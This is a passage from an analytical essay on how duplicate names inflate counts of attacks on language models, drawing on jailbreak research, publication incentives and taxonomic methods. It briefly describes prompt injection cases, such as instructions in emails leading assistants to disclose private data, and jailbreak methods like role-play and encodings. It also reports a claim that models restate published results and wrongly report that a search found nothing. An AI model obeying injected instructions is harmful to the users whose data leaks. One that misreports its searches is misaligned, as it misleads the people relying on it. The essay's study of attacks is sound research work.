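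If the average paper claims a new attacks and mentions b old ones, the novelty rate is

a / (a + b).

The published totals give both numbers:

| Period | New attacks claimed per paper | Old attacks mentioned per paper | Novelty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 52.4% |
| Second half of 2023 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 26.9% |
| First half of 2024 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 19.1% |
| Second half of 2024 | 1.2 | 6.9 | 14.7% |
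| First half of 2025 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 16.8% |
| Second half of 2025 | 1.4 | 6.5 | 17.9% |
| First half of 2026 (part) | 1.4 | 5.4 | 20.4% |

The first row covers only three papers, too few to rely on. Between late 2023 and late 2024, the average number of new attacks claimed per paper fell, and the number of old attacks mentioned rose considerably. If papers in late 2024 had still mentioned an average of 4.4 old attacks, the rate would have been about 21% instead of 14.7%. Roughly half of the fall in the rate therefore came from papers mentioning more old attacks for comparison.

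Gemini could also have lowered the rate by missing new attacks, since it tended to miss lesser-known attacks and a new attack is lesser-known almost by definition. The team replies that new attacks are hard to miss because the papers introducing them describe them at length, and that the rate has risen since late 2024. Both points are partly convincing. The rise also means that the rate has not really settled at 18%, so the rate is weak evidence that the field is running out of new attacks.

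The comparisons distort differences between kinds of attack even more. The team interprets the 11% novelty rate for attack-generation methods as a sign that researchers there have moved from discovery to refinement, and the much higher rates for some other kinds as a sign of rapid expansion. Dividing the novelty claims by the number of distinct attacks instead of by mentions removes most of the contrast.

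| Kind of attack | Distinct attacks | Claimed as new | Share of mentions | Share of distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 1,350 | 628 | 21.9% | 47% |
| Prompt injection | 267 | 148 | 31.4% | 55% |
| Disclosure of information | 84 | 40 | 39.6% | 48% |
| Interference with text generation | 62 | 34 | 41.5% | 55% |
| Disruption of service | 103 | 46 | 34.3% | 45% |
| Methods for generating attacks | 492 | 270 | 11.0% | 55% |

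Methods for generating attacks receive five mentions each on average, compared with barely more than one for disclosure attacks. A few frequently mentioned methods, including GCG, are enough to make an active area look fully explored.

### Attacks without a first paper

Of the 2,521 groups, 1,133 include a paper that introduced the attack. The other 1,388, or 55%, are in the collection because later papers mention them. The collection has no starting date for these, so a discovery curve based on claims of novelty leaves them out.

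The database probably lacks many of the original papers, and Promptfoo publishes no rules for what it includes. To test its coverage, the team identified 26 papers that belonged in the database from the references of an independent survey of attacks on AI agents. The database contained eight of them. The classification still included the techniques from the other 18, because papers in the database cited them. A missing paper therefore has little effect on the list of categories, but it removes the evidence of when an attack first appeared.

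The database has 305 papers from the unfinished first half of 2026 and three from the first half of 2023. Its gaps are probably worst in the early years, which would make the curve of papers over time start too low and rise too steeply. The database also includes only English-language papers from a single preprint server.

Gemini also recorded where each old attack came from, and the team checked 100 of these attributions. It found 72 correct and 14 wrong, and the other 14 were for generic names with no clear originator. Many of the wrong ones credited the first academic paper to study an attack that had come from an online community. Anyone who dates jailbreaks using only the academic literature would make the same mistake.

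### How prompt injection got its name

Prompt injection first became widely known outside academic journals. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, credit it to Riley Goodside and Simon Willison. In September 2022 Goodside showed publicly that text typed into an application built on OpenAI's GPT-3 could override the developer's instructions. Willison, a programmer, named the problem within days, by analogy with SQL injection. The security company Preamble then disclosed that it had privately reported the same weakness to OpenAI in May, calling it "command injection". If Preamble's account is right, Goodside's demonstration was a rediscovery, and reading the literature could not have prevented it.

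The meaning of "prompt injection" has since shifted. Iyer and colleagues use the term only for instructions that arrive through outside material, such as web pages and files, and classify direct attempts to override instructions as jailbreaking. This definition excludes the demonstrations that gave prompt injection its name. The paper they cite for attacks through outside material is from 2023, so the class dates from 2022 or 2023 depending on the definition.

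They also divide prompt injection finely, into 47 categories. Fifteen of these separate attacks by the kind of data source that carries the instructions, and 19 cover agents and their tools. A rule that grouped attacks by broad mechanism would put all 47 in one class.

Security companies have divided prompt injection further by naming flaws in single products. In 2025 Aim Security announced "EchoLeak" in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Radware announced "ShadowLeak" in ChatGPT's research agent. In both cases, instructions in an email could lead an assistant to disclose private data. A separate name brings the security company publicity and helps customers find out whether a product they use is affected, but a compiler should record the two flaws as variants of one class.

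A new name can also come with a new explanation. In 2026 Willison recommended *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell on how badly models distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input. Because the title includes the established name, nobody is likely to count role confusion as a separate attack. But Willison's weblog lists his post about the paper under "jailbreaking", so a compiler who relied on such labels could misclassify it.

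### Rando's case against variants

*Do not write that jailbreak paper* (Rando, 2025) argues that researchers should stop writing most jailbreak papers. It compares work on jailbreaks to the ImageNet competition, in which teams competed to label a standard set of photographs slightly more accurately. The typical paper, it says, takes models known to be vulnerable to one method and shows that a modified method succeeds 5% more often. Researchers already know that fictional role-play and encoded requests can defeat safety training, so another story or another encoding teaches them little.

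Rando would still welcome a paper that breaks a defence that its makers call robust, or explores a new kind of system, such as an agent. Authors can ask whether they expect to find a new vulnerability or only a better attack on an old one.

*Do not write that jailbreak paper* uses the history of the buffer overflow as a model for jailbreak research. A buffer overflow is a flaw in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. After a famous article explained how to exploit it, the research that mattered introduced defences or fundamentally different ways to exploit the flaw. Researchers did not publish hundreds of papers on further overflows.

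The comparison is fair for academic papers, but people kept finding overflows in individual programs for decades. Many of those findings went into lists such as CVE, where security researchers could record a variant without presenting it as a scientific advance. Also, a programmer who learns of an overflow can correct the faulty code, but nobody yet knows how to remove the weakness that jailbreaks exploit.

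The essay gives examples but no count. The figures from Iyer and colleagues support its argument fairly well, since more than 60% of the attacks claimed as new shared a category with another attack, and Rando would probably merge many of those categories. Rando also observes that researchers still test models with the original GCG rather than its slightly improved successors. GCG appears in 44% of the papers that mention any attack, which is consistent with this, though familiarity may explain its popularity just as well as merit.

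It is hard to distinguish a new attack from an improved version of an old one. Researchers can compare two adversarial examples under the same limit on how much the input may change, but Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks have no such limit, because any text might draw out forbidden output. Some tricks are plainly trivial, such as asking a model to repeat a harmful passage that the attacker supplies. Beyond those, Rando and colleagues find no universal standard for which inputs count as "valid" or "novel". This is a problem for Rando's essay, which asks authors and reviewers to apply such a standard.

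They also report that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automated searches do. That may help explain why the attacks have so many names, since a person who invents one by hand has no shared formula for classifying it.

### What variants can test

Rando answers objections from colleagues in the version of the essay on ICLR Blogposts, a site attached to a leading machine-learning conference. Some said that even incremental papers draw people into the field and build knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees but would prefer those people to work on more promising problems. Others said that authors judge the importance of their own work poorly, which Rando accepts as a reason to ask outsiders for their opinion early.

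A stronger argument for variants is that they test whether a defence works against attacks its designers did not anticipate. As Rando and colleagues note, developers who train models to resist prompt injection mostly train them on known attacks, so success against those attacks is weak evidence that the models will resist others.

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, show that testing a defence against only a few attacks can greatly overstate how well it works. They reviewed 272 studies and ran 20 attacks against 11 models, none of them among the newest available, with and without nine defences. One defence, which adds a specially tuned safety instruction to the model's input, reduced harmful answers by 36 percentage points against two of the attacks but increased them by 15 to 26 points against four others. Across all the attacks, harmful answers rose by about three points, although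 there was no clear effect when a different automated judge scored the answers.

That experiment compared quite different attacks, so it is better evidence for testing against a varied set than for testing against small modifications. But small modifications can matter too. The defence Carlini broke by changing one character in the attack code had looked strong against its designers' version.

The same experiments cast doubt on papers whose main result is a slightly higher success rate, because changes in the test setup shifted the measured rates by far more than a gain of, say, five points. Some attacks use a second language model to help write their text. When Hong and colleagues changed only that helper, one attack's success rate against the same model went from 27% to 61%. The automated judge rated 6% of one batch of answers harmful when it was given the original harmful request, but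 93% of the same answers when it was given the attacker's rewritten version.

It may also be chance. If two attacks each succeed about half the time on separate samples of 100 requests, the standard error of the difference between their rates is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.07,

or seven percentage points. Using the same requests for both attacks usually reduces the error, but a five-point gain on a test of that size would still need careful checking.

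Some of the apparent resistance to attacks was also illusory. Ministral-8B, a small model, gave harmful answers to 55% of plain harmful requests but to only 25% on average after an attack had rewritten them, in some cases because it could not understand the rewritten request. An attack that fails for this reason may succeed on a more capable successor, so an old, unchanged attack can look like a new danger.

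Models also change when their makers patch them. Rando and colleagues complain that companies update closed models without saying so, which leaves outsiders unsure what they have tested. Rando argues in an essay that defeating a patch with a small change to the attack contributes little, because patches are known not to repair the underlying weakness. This is right about scientific novelty, but the company still has to test its latest patch to know whether it works. Hong and colleagues treat their results on hosted models as measurements from a particular date and recommend repeating the same tests over time.

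Patching can lead to new names for an old weakness even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a company blocks a published jailbreak without announcing it. A researcher then finds that the original version fails but a modified one works, and publishes the modified version under a new name. The experiment is sound and the company can use the result, but the model has the same weakness it had before the patch.

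Rando and colleagues suggest that papers state whether they aim to expose a practical security problem or to advance scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge them accordingly. If authors did this, someone compiling a record of AI failures could enter the May result as a dated test of one product and would have no reason to list it as a new class of attack.

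## How publication incentives reward new names

Rando wants researchers to stop writing most jailbreak papers, which raises the question of why they write them. A common answer is that academic publishing rewards them for it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reviewers and readers reward novelty.
2. A new name makes a result look novel.
3. Checks against earlier work are weak.
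4. Names therefore multiply faster than failure classes.

The premises have to work together. Suppose a researcher has found a variant of a known failure and can submit it under the established name or a new one. Let p be the chance that a conference accepts the paper under the established name. Under a new name, the chance is q if the reviewers do not recognise the failure and r if they do, and the chance that they recognise it is d. The new name gives better odds if

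(1 − d)q + dr > p, or equivalently d < (q − p) / (q − r).

If p is 20%, q is 35% and r is 10% (all invented values), a new name helps as long as reviewers recognise fewer than 60% of renamed failures. If reviewers did not reward novelty, or if a new name did not suggest it, q would be no higher than p and renaming would not help.

If reviewers accept papers with new names more often, new names will accumulate in the literature even if no author chose one to improve the chance of acceptance.

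### Rewards for novelty

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) analysed 100 highly cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 meetings of two leading machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. The researchers annotated over 3,500 sentences for the qualities that the papers presented as desirable. Novelty appeared in 77% of the papers, less often than performance (96%), generalisation (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%) and efficiency (84%).

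Authors mostly claimed novelty for a method or a theoretical result. Very few recommended their work for applying an existing method to a new domain. Finding a known failure in a new kind of product is a similar contribution, so a researcher who does this has a reason to present the failure itself as new.

The high score for building on past work counts against the argument, because a field whose leading papers nearly all openly build on earlier work does not routinely hide its predecessors. However, Birhane and colleagues point out that authors mention past work partly to introduce what is new in their own.

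A bigger problem is that the sample contains only successful papers. If 77% of rejected papers also claim novelty, the claim may bring no advantage. Birhane and colleagues treat the claims as evidence of what the community rewards because authors write to persuade reviewers. That inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Pairs of annotators also agreed only moderately on which values a paper contained (kappa = 0.45).

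*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. It found that AI fields such as computer vision stress performance, generalisability and novelty. Researchers in computational biology and human-computer interaction were less likely to mention novelty than those in traditional areas of computer science. One would expect such differences if each community has its own rewards.

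But Jiang and colleagues relied on word lists and treated stock phrases such as "propose a technique" as signs of novelty. A field that mostly publishes techniques would score highly for novelty whatever its reviewers wanted. Birhane and colleagues had warned that automatic methods favour values that are easy to spot.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) write in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that peer review in machine learning "places a premium on technical novelty". They cite work by Melis and colleagues, who showed that better tuning explained a series of improvements that earlier papers had credited to new network designs. A design that had hardly changed since 1997 did best once it was tuned as carefully as the others. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that the field's rapid growth makes the problem worse, since inexperienced reviewers may be more likely to demand new designs.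 They write from experience and call their account of the causes speculation.

The first premise is probably true, but none of this work shows how large the reward is. Measuring it would require having reviewers score the same paper with and without its claims of novelty, and none of the three teams ran that experiment.

### What a new name does

Lipton and Steinhardt also complain about misused terms, but many of their examples do not support the second premise. Deep-learning researchers came to use "deconvolution", the established name of a mathematical operation, for a different operation. An influential paper loosely used "covariate shift", which refers to a specific kind of change in data, and by 2018 that paper was the first Google Scholar result for the term. Both are cases of jingle, in which one name is used for different things, so a list of names is too short.

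"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" criticizes suggestive names such as "thought vectors" and "consciousness prior" because they bring in implications that nobody has argued for. Names for failures can do the same. Someone who called an essay-marking program's preference for long essays "verbosity capture" would imply that something had taken control of the program, without having to show it. Once such a term has a technical meaning, later authors must either repeat it or replace it, and every replacement adds a synonym.

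Unlike these examples, a case in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) shows readers mistaking a known result for a new one because of its name. Gupta and Pruthi studied research proposals written by language models. Experts in an earlier study by Si and colleagues had rated such proposals as more novel than human ones.

One of the four proposals that Si's team published as examples described a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers. It matched a 2023 method step by step but used different terms. The original paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly items are connected, became a "resonance graph". The 2023 paper's authors confirmed the match, which the reviewers in Si's study had missed.

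This is only one case, and it concerns a method rather than a failure, but it is still useful evidence because the new vocabulary was enough to mislead experts who knew the field.

Si's system produced ideas in bulk and discarded any that looked too similar to the papers it could find. A filter of this kind lets through copies that use different wording, which could explain the new term even though the language model had no career to advance. Peer review could similarly favour unfamiliar terms in papers by human authors, even if nobody chose those terms to deceive.

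### How far back researchers look

People who do not read older work cannot compare their results with it, so several teams have measured the age of the works that researchers cite. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 71,500 papers on natural language processing, the field that deals with language models. About 62% of the cited works had appeared in the five years before the citing paper, and only about 17% were more than ten years old. The share of these older works peaked near 30% in 2014 and had fallen to about 17.5% by 2021.

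Longer reference lists account for much of that fall. The average list grew by about 42% over the same period, so an author who would have cited 100 works in 2014 cited about 142 in 2021. Roughly 30 of the 100 were old, compared with 25 of the 142. The number of old works fell by about a sixth, while their share fell by about two-fifths.

*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) compared about 300,000 papers from 15 fields and found that references were getting younger mainly in AI.

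| Field | Mean age of references in 2013 (years) | Mean age in 2022 (years) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 17.6 | 7.2 | −59% |
| NLP | 10.9 | 6.2 | −44% |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 | −38% |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 | −30% |
| Cryptography and security | 9.7 | 7.6 | −22% |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 | +10% |

Nguyen and Eger doubt that this is a bias. In their view, new knowledge simply replaces old knowledge faster in a fast-moving field. Growth alone could also have much the same effect. If the number of papers published each year grows at a steady rate g, then papers of age a make up a share of the literature proportional to e^(−ga), and the mean age of a paper is

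1 / g.

The average paper is 12.5 years old in a literature growing at 8% a year and 6.25 years old in one growing at 16%. Authors who picked their references at random would cite much younger papers in the faster-growing field, even if they were no more likely to overlook older work.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, reject growth in the number of papers as the main explanation. Using a database of about 240 million papers, they found that citation of older work had fallen from its peak by 12.8% in NLP and 5.5% in machine learning. The decline persisted after they adjusted for the number of papers. But their adjustment divides the mean age of references by the logarithm of that number, which makes a decline look steeper as the number grows. It cannot remove the effect of growth, so the disagreement remains unsettled.

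A reference list of mostly recent papers may also be adequate. Someone who reported a prompt injection in 2026 had to look back about four years to find the first work on that class of attack, whereas Szegedy's team would have had to look back nine years to find the work on spam filters. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure forgotten work directly, because it takes an expert to decide which older papers were relevant.

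### How well checks find a copy

Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to assume that 50 machine-written research documents contained copied work and to look for the sources. The experts judged 18 of the documents (36%) to be copies or substantial borrowings, and the source papers' authors confirmed 12 of these (24% of the total). None of the documents acknowledged its source.

The study had no comparison group of human proposals, so it does not show that machines copy more than people do. The instruction to assume copying may also have biased the experts, and in four cases the source authors lowered an expert's score by at least two points on a five-point scale. But the 12 confirmed cases do not depend only on the experts' judgment. They include proposals that Si's team had published as good examples, so people find more copying when they are asked to look for it. Reviewers with several papers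 to judge have much less time to look.

Gupta and Pruthi then had GPT-4o reword 480 published papers as new proposals and tested whether software could catch the copies.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The copy and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The copy and an academic search engine | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The copy alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models were good at recognising a match once they had both papers. If they judged equally well when they had to search, Claude's searches found about 58% of the sources and GPT-4o's about 77% (the second row divided by the first). Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 copies the team submitted. The models tested were from 2024, and newer ones may search better.

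Finding the earlier paper is therefore harder than recognising it. A search usually starts from words, so a new name interferes with it. This supports the third premise better than the age of references does, though reworded methods may be easier or harder to trace than renamed failures.

### Researchers who never saw the earlier work

Surplus names may also arise because researchers in separate fields do not read each other's work, and someone who does not know that a failure has a name will have to invent one. Wahle and colleagues list deliberate omission, forgetting and lack of awareness as possible reasons for not citing relevant work, and they think lack of awareness is especially likely across fields. Lipton and Steinhardt, who attribute a good deal to incentives, also suggest that newcomers redefine terms because they have never come across the old ones.

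Reference lists could help show whether incentives or ignorance cause renaming. If incentives do, some authors will cite the earlier report and still give the failure a new name. If ignorance does, only authors who do not cite the earlier report will use new names. An invented sample of 100 later reports, all describing failures that already had names, illustrates this test.

| | Cites the earlier report | Does not cite it |
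|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old name | 45 | 5 |
| Uses a new name | 15 | 35 |

Of the 50 new names, 35 come from authors who did not cite the earlier report of the failure and may not have known about it. Ignorance cannot easily explain the other 15, whose authors cited the earlier report and renamed the failure anyway.

This test would need some safeguards. Authors can leave out an earlier report on purpose, which might show up if they had cited it in previous papers. They can also add a citation because a reviewer asked for it, so the first public draft is better evidence than the final version. And an author may cite an earlier report without seeing that it describes the same failure.

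A second test would track renaming after someone publishes the connection between two literatures. If researchers rename failures because they don't know the earlier work, renaming should decline as the connection becomes known. The publication date of Biggio and Roli's history of attacks on machine learning could serve as one starting point.

Singh and colleagues, Nguyen and Eger, and Wahle and colleagues measured the age of references but did not examine whether authors renamed what they cited. They ran neither test, and their figures are consistent with both explanations.

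Ignorance of earlier work could explain the rediscovery of adversarial examples, since researchers on spam, watermarks and deep networks developed similar attacks with little contact. Publication incentives seem a more plausible explanation for the new names given to jailbreaks, because an author who compares a new attack with GCG evidently knows about GCG. But that author would need a label to distinguish the two attacks in a table of results, regardless of what reviewers wanted. GCG's 29 names are poor evidence for either explanation, since many are probably abbreviations.

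The two causes also reinforce each other. A researcher under pressure to publish has less time to read and may never look for a predecessor, since looking brings no reward. This researcher would count as ignorant under the citation test, which identifies the immediate cause of a new name but can miss the incentive behind it.

Language models may add a new way for people to mistake known results for new ones. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that a model can restate a published result without its source and then, when the user asks, report that a search found nothing similar, so the user announces the result as new in good faith. Mossel does not measure how often this happens. *ResearchAgent* (2024), which describes a program for generating research ideas, already included a warning that the program's output might closely mirror existing work.

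### Failures that nobody has a reason to publish

The same incentives keep failures out of the record. A company gains little from publishing a failure that embarrasses it, and a researcher gains little from reporting one that reviewers will call well known. Researchers in evolutionary computation often fixed a loophole and published only the final, successful run.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten papers on AI alignment, the study of how to keep capable AI systems acting in line with human values, for signs of selective reporting. Only one met the standard for complete reporting, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with so few of them, the true rate of complete reporting could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%. The result is not yet an estimate for the field, but it is a reason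 to run the larger study that Navaie plans.

Unlike unpublished failures, unpublished null results make a known failure look more widespread than it is, without changing the number of failure classes on record. Suppose five teams each try a known jailbreak on a different new model, and it works on two. If only those two teams publish, the jailbreak seems to work on every model tested.

Silence about known failures can also mislead anyone who tries to explain new names. Suppose 100 teams come across the same known failure:

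| | Teams | Teams that publish |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the failure | 60 | 12 |
| Think it is new | 40 | 24 |

Only 40% of the teams did not recognise the failure as a known one, but they produced two-thirds of the published reports. Most of the teams that recognised it did not publish, because a known failure was not worth a paper. Because of this incentive, the citation test would overstate ignorance and make it look like the main cause.

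### The case for a memorable name

In 2014 two teams independently found a serious flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. The flaw had a CVE identifier, but one of the teams also named it Heartbleed and gave it a logo and a website. It became international news, and many people who would never have looked up the identifier heard that they had something to fix.

Heartbleed was also unusually dangerous, so its fame does not prove that names speed up repairs. To test whether they do, someone would have to compare named and unnamed flaws of similar severity, and account for the fact that people tend to name the flaws they already consider important.

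Willison drew attention to prompt injection by giving it a name that people could search for and study. Developers still have no reliable way to remove the weakness.

A good name can reduce duplication. Krakovna's list gave people who had seen specification gaming a place to send their examples, which brought together cases from several fields. Lipton and Steinhardt criticize vague terms but accept that a broad term can be useful if it reflects an idea that unites its meanings.

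New names damage the record when nothing links them to earlier ones. The name "EchoLeak" causes no trouble for someone compiling AI failures if the announcement describes it as a prompt injection in one product. A security flaw with a brand name usually also has a CVE identifier, which lets people match reports that use different names. Someone who names a new jailbreak does not have to give it a similar identifier.

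### Reforms

Journals can discourage renaming by making variants of known failures easier to publish under their established names. Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a journal launched in 2022, asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of its readers would be interested. It does not require novelty, so a careful test of a known failure on a new system should have a fair chance there. But a journal cannot change what employers and readers reward, and authors who expect more credit for a conference paper will still write for conference reviewers.

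Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers ask whether they might have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. If two papers achieve the same improvement, Lipton and Steinhardt would prefer one with a single simple idea and two negative results to one that combines three ideas without testing them separately. In research on failures, this preference would help an author who found a known failure in one system and reported that two others did not have it.

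They also want machine-learning conferences to publish more critical work, and others have since proposed separate tracks for refutations. Either change would give researchers a way to get credit for pointing out that two named failures are the same. They currently get little credit for this kind of work. Birhane and colleagues found that highly cited papers rarely criticised other papers' datasets, methods or goals. But a refutation appears only after the new name is in use, and many readers of the original paper may never see it.

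Lipton and Steinhardt also propose authoritative surveys that replace exaggerated names with sober ones. Such a survey could be very useful to someone compiling a record of AI failures, but only if it lists the old names beside the new ones, because otherwise it adds another name for the same failure.

A prior-art statement, an idea borrowed from patent law, would affect d, the chance that reviewers recognise the failure. Authors would name the closest earlier report, explain how theirs differs and list their search terms. The list may be the most valuable item, since the tests by Gupta and Pruthi suggest that searching is the hard part, and a reviewer from another field could see at once which term was missing.

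Authors could easily treat such a statement as a formality, especially if they had a language model write it. When Gupta and Pruthi asked models to add citations to their proposals, the models typically named a few well-known papers. Even a poor statement would record what the authors claimed to know when they submitted the paper, which is what the citation test requires.

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for research on AI safety and alignment. It would require researchers to report null and negative results, and to commission at least one independent team to try to break any major safety claim. Reviewers would score papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. In a trial on eight papers, agreement between scorers was good (a kappa of 0.79).

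The code would probably do more to recover missing results than to prevent surplus names. None of the eight principles, as Navaie summarises them, requires researchers to check whether somebody has already reported the same failure, so a paper could score well on all of them and still rename an old one. A ninth principle could add this check. Getting people to adopt the code is harder, because the first researchers to publish their null results put themselves at a disadvantage to their competitors. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem for journals, funders and laboratories to solve.

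Mossel mainly advises researchers to search the literature carefully before claiming a result that a language model gave them. Mossel also suggests waiting longer between depositing scientific work and releasing it publicly, to make it less attractive as training material. For reports of AI failures, the delay would probably backfire, because other researchers could find and name the same failure while the first report was still under embargo.

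## Correcting the count for duplicate names

Reforms to publishing could slow the arrival of new synonyms, but they would not remove the ones already in the literature. A compiler can correct a record for them in four steps:

1. Fix a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same failure.
2. Merge all the names that refer to the same class under that rule.
3. Backdate each class to its earliest known demonstration.
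4. Estimate how many synonyms nobody has noticed yet, and reduce the total accordingly.

The order of the steps matters because nobody can find the earliest demonstration of a class before collecting the reports under all its names. The last step lowers the total without identifying the surplus names.

### A record of 100 reports

An invented record shows the first three steps. It has 100 reports under 60 names, of which 50 appear once each and 10 appear five times each. The compiler reads the reports and finds that 30 of the single-use names are synonyms of the 10 common names, three for each. That leaves 30 classes, 10 with eight reports each and 20 with one each.

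If a share p of N names is surplus, the number of classes is N(1 − p), and the count of names exceeds it by the proportion

Np / N(1 − p) = p / (1 − p).

Here p, the share of surplus names, is 50%, so the list of names overstates the number of classes by 100%. The percentage overstatement is always larger than p. If a quarter of the names are surplus, the count is a third too high, and if four-fifths are surplus, the count is five times the true figure.

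Accounting for dates changes the result further. Suppose that 20 of the names first appeared in the first half of the period and 40 in the second, including four of the ten common names. In each of those four cases, someone had already described the failure in the first half, under a name that nobody else adopted.

| Stage of the correction | New in the first half | New in the second half | Total |
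|---|---|---|---|
| Names as published | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Synonyms merged, each class dated by its commonest name | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Classes backdated | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Discovery halved in the corrected record, although it appears to have doubled when counted by published names. Most of the correction comes from merging duplicate names. Backdating then moves four classes into the first half without changing the total.

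*Nomenclatural stability and the longevity of helminth species names*, a paper on parasitic worms, explains that when two names turn out to refer to one species, zoologists keep the earlier one. Someone compiling AI failures has no reason to copy this convention, since few readers would look for adversarial examples under a term from the literature on watermarks. The compiler can use the familiar name as the heading, take the date from the earliest report, and list every other name so that people can still search for it.

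### Synonyms that nobody has noticed

Biologists need the fourth step because they often name the same species twice without realising it. The share of names that experts have already rejected understates the problem, because experts have had little time to examine recent names.

Andrew Solow and colleagues tried to correct for duplicate names in 1995 with data on thrips, an order of tiny insects. According to the University of Bristol, experts had found errors in 22% of the 6,112 named species. Solow's team fitted a probability distribution to the number of errors discovered each year and estimated that the true rate was 39%.

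Both percentages are shares of all the names ever proposed, not of the accepted names. An error rate of 22% leaves about 4,770 accepted species, while one of 39% leaves about 3,730. Roughly 1,040 of the accepted names were therefore undetected errors, which made the list of accepted species about 28% too long.

The reasoning behind such an estimate is simple. Let s be the true share of synonyms among names of a certain age a, and let G(a) be the share of synonyms that experts notice within a years. Then

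share noticed so far = s × G(a), and so s = share noticed so far / G(a).

We can estimate G from older names, which experts have had time to sort out. For example, suppose 40 new names enter a record, and a year later people have recognised two of them as synonyms. If people usually notice a tenth of synonyms in the first year, about 20 of the 40 names are synonyms, so the record shows 38 classes when there are about 20.

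The table extends this example. Each group of 40 names contains 20 synonyms, and each year experts find a tenth of the synonyms not yet found. Figures are rounded to whole names.

| Years since the names appeared | Synonyms noticed | Classes shown | True classes | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 38 | 20 | 90% |
| 5 | 8 | 32 | 20 | 60% |
| 10 | 13 | 27 | 20 | 35% |
| 20 | 18 | 22 | 20 | 10% |

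If 40 such names had arrived every year for twenty years, a curve drawn today would show 22 new classes in the first year and 38 in the last. Discovery would seem to have sped up by more than 70%, though the true rate never changed. Hidden synonyms therefore inflate the newest part of any discovery curve the most.

The effect appears in real data on fossil mammals. *Skeletons in the Closet*, a 2001 conference abstract, compares the names of hoofed mammals with those of rodents and insect-eaters, which are on average 20 to 30 years newer. The newer names are less than half as likely to be invalid, but twice as many of the invalid ones are still in use. The abstract also reports that names improved only irregularly during the twentieth century, and that the lack of time to check new names mattered more than their quality.

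The largest corrections are also the least certain. If people had noticed three synonyms among the 40 new names instead of two, the estimated number of synonyms would have risen from 20 to 30, leaving 10 true classes instead of 20. A compiler with so few cases should give a range for the latest year or leave that year off the curve.

### Rejected names that return

Experts sometimes restore a name that they had rejected. John Alroy, the palaeobiologist whose work the 2001 abstract presents, devised a method that allows for this. Suppose that experts reject a proportion x of the valid names each year and restore a proportion y of the rejected ones. If v is the share of names that currently count as valid, then in one year v changes by

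y(1 − v) − xv.

The share settles when restorations balance rejections, which happens when xv = y(1 − v), or

v = y / (x + y).

Alroy calls this the *flux ratio*. If experts reject 2% of valid names a year and restore 3% of rejected ones, the valid share settles at 60%. New names all start as valid, and the gap between their valid share and 60% shrinks by 5% a year. After about 14 years, about 80% still count as valid, so half of the eventual rejections are still to come.

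The two rates need different denominators because x is a proportion of valid names and y is a proportion of rejected names. Dividing both numbers of changes by the total number of names would make the two rates equal once the valid share had settled, and would give a valid share of 50% for every group of animals.

In the 2001 abstract, experts accepted about 69% of some 5,200 names, but the flux ratio implied that no more than 58% were valid. More than 16% of the accepted names were therefore invalid, and the count of species was more than 19% too high. Alroy gave larger figures in his fuller 2002 study. He predicted that scientists will eventually discard 24 to 31% of current names, according to Nautilus' *The End of Species*. By the formula p / (1 − p), this makes counts of species about 32 to 45% too high. Alroy's own upper figure is 44%, presumably because he did not round before dividing.

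The University of Bristol gives the same study's corrected error rate as 50%, which seems to be a share of all names ever proposed, including those that experts had already rejected. Anyone who used 50% instead of 31% in the formula would conclude that the list of accepted species was twice as long as it should be. The same mistake is possible with AI failures, because a compiler may have merged some names before estimating how many duplicates are left.

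The flux ratio measures future agreement among experts, which may differ from the truth. "Validity is a matter of opinion, not proof," Alroy told Times Higher Education, adding that the method estimates the share of names that experts would reject after infinite debate. If all experts share a mistaken idea of what separates two species, the estimate includes their mistake.

Solow and Benton (2010), in *On the flux ratio method and the number of valid species names*, reported an error in the method and published a correction. Alroy answered with *On the flux ratio method and correcting incorrect forms of correct equations* (2016), a title that implies the original equation was right and his critics had corrected a faulty version of it. Solow then replied to Alroy. The dispute makes the exact percentages for mammals less certain, but the count needs correcting for duplicate names whoever was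 right. Solow's older method, which ignores restorations and assumes a fixed stock of valid names, gave similar results for mammals in 2001.

Alroy's answer is dated by the year the publisher put it online, but the Paleontological Society (2011) had already printed it, with Solow's reply, in September 2011. The online date could mislead a compiler in the same way as the late preprint of Biggio's 2013 paper.

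### Finding a rate for AI failures

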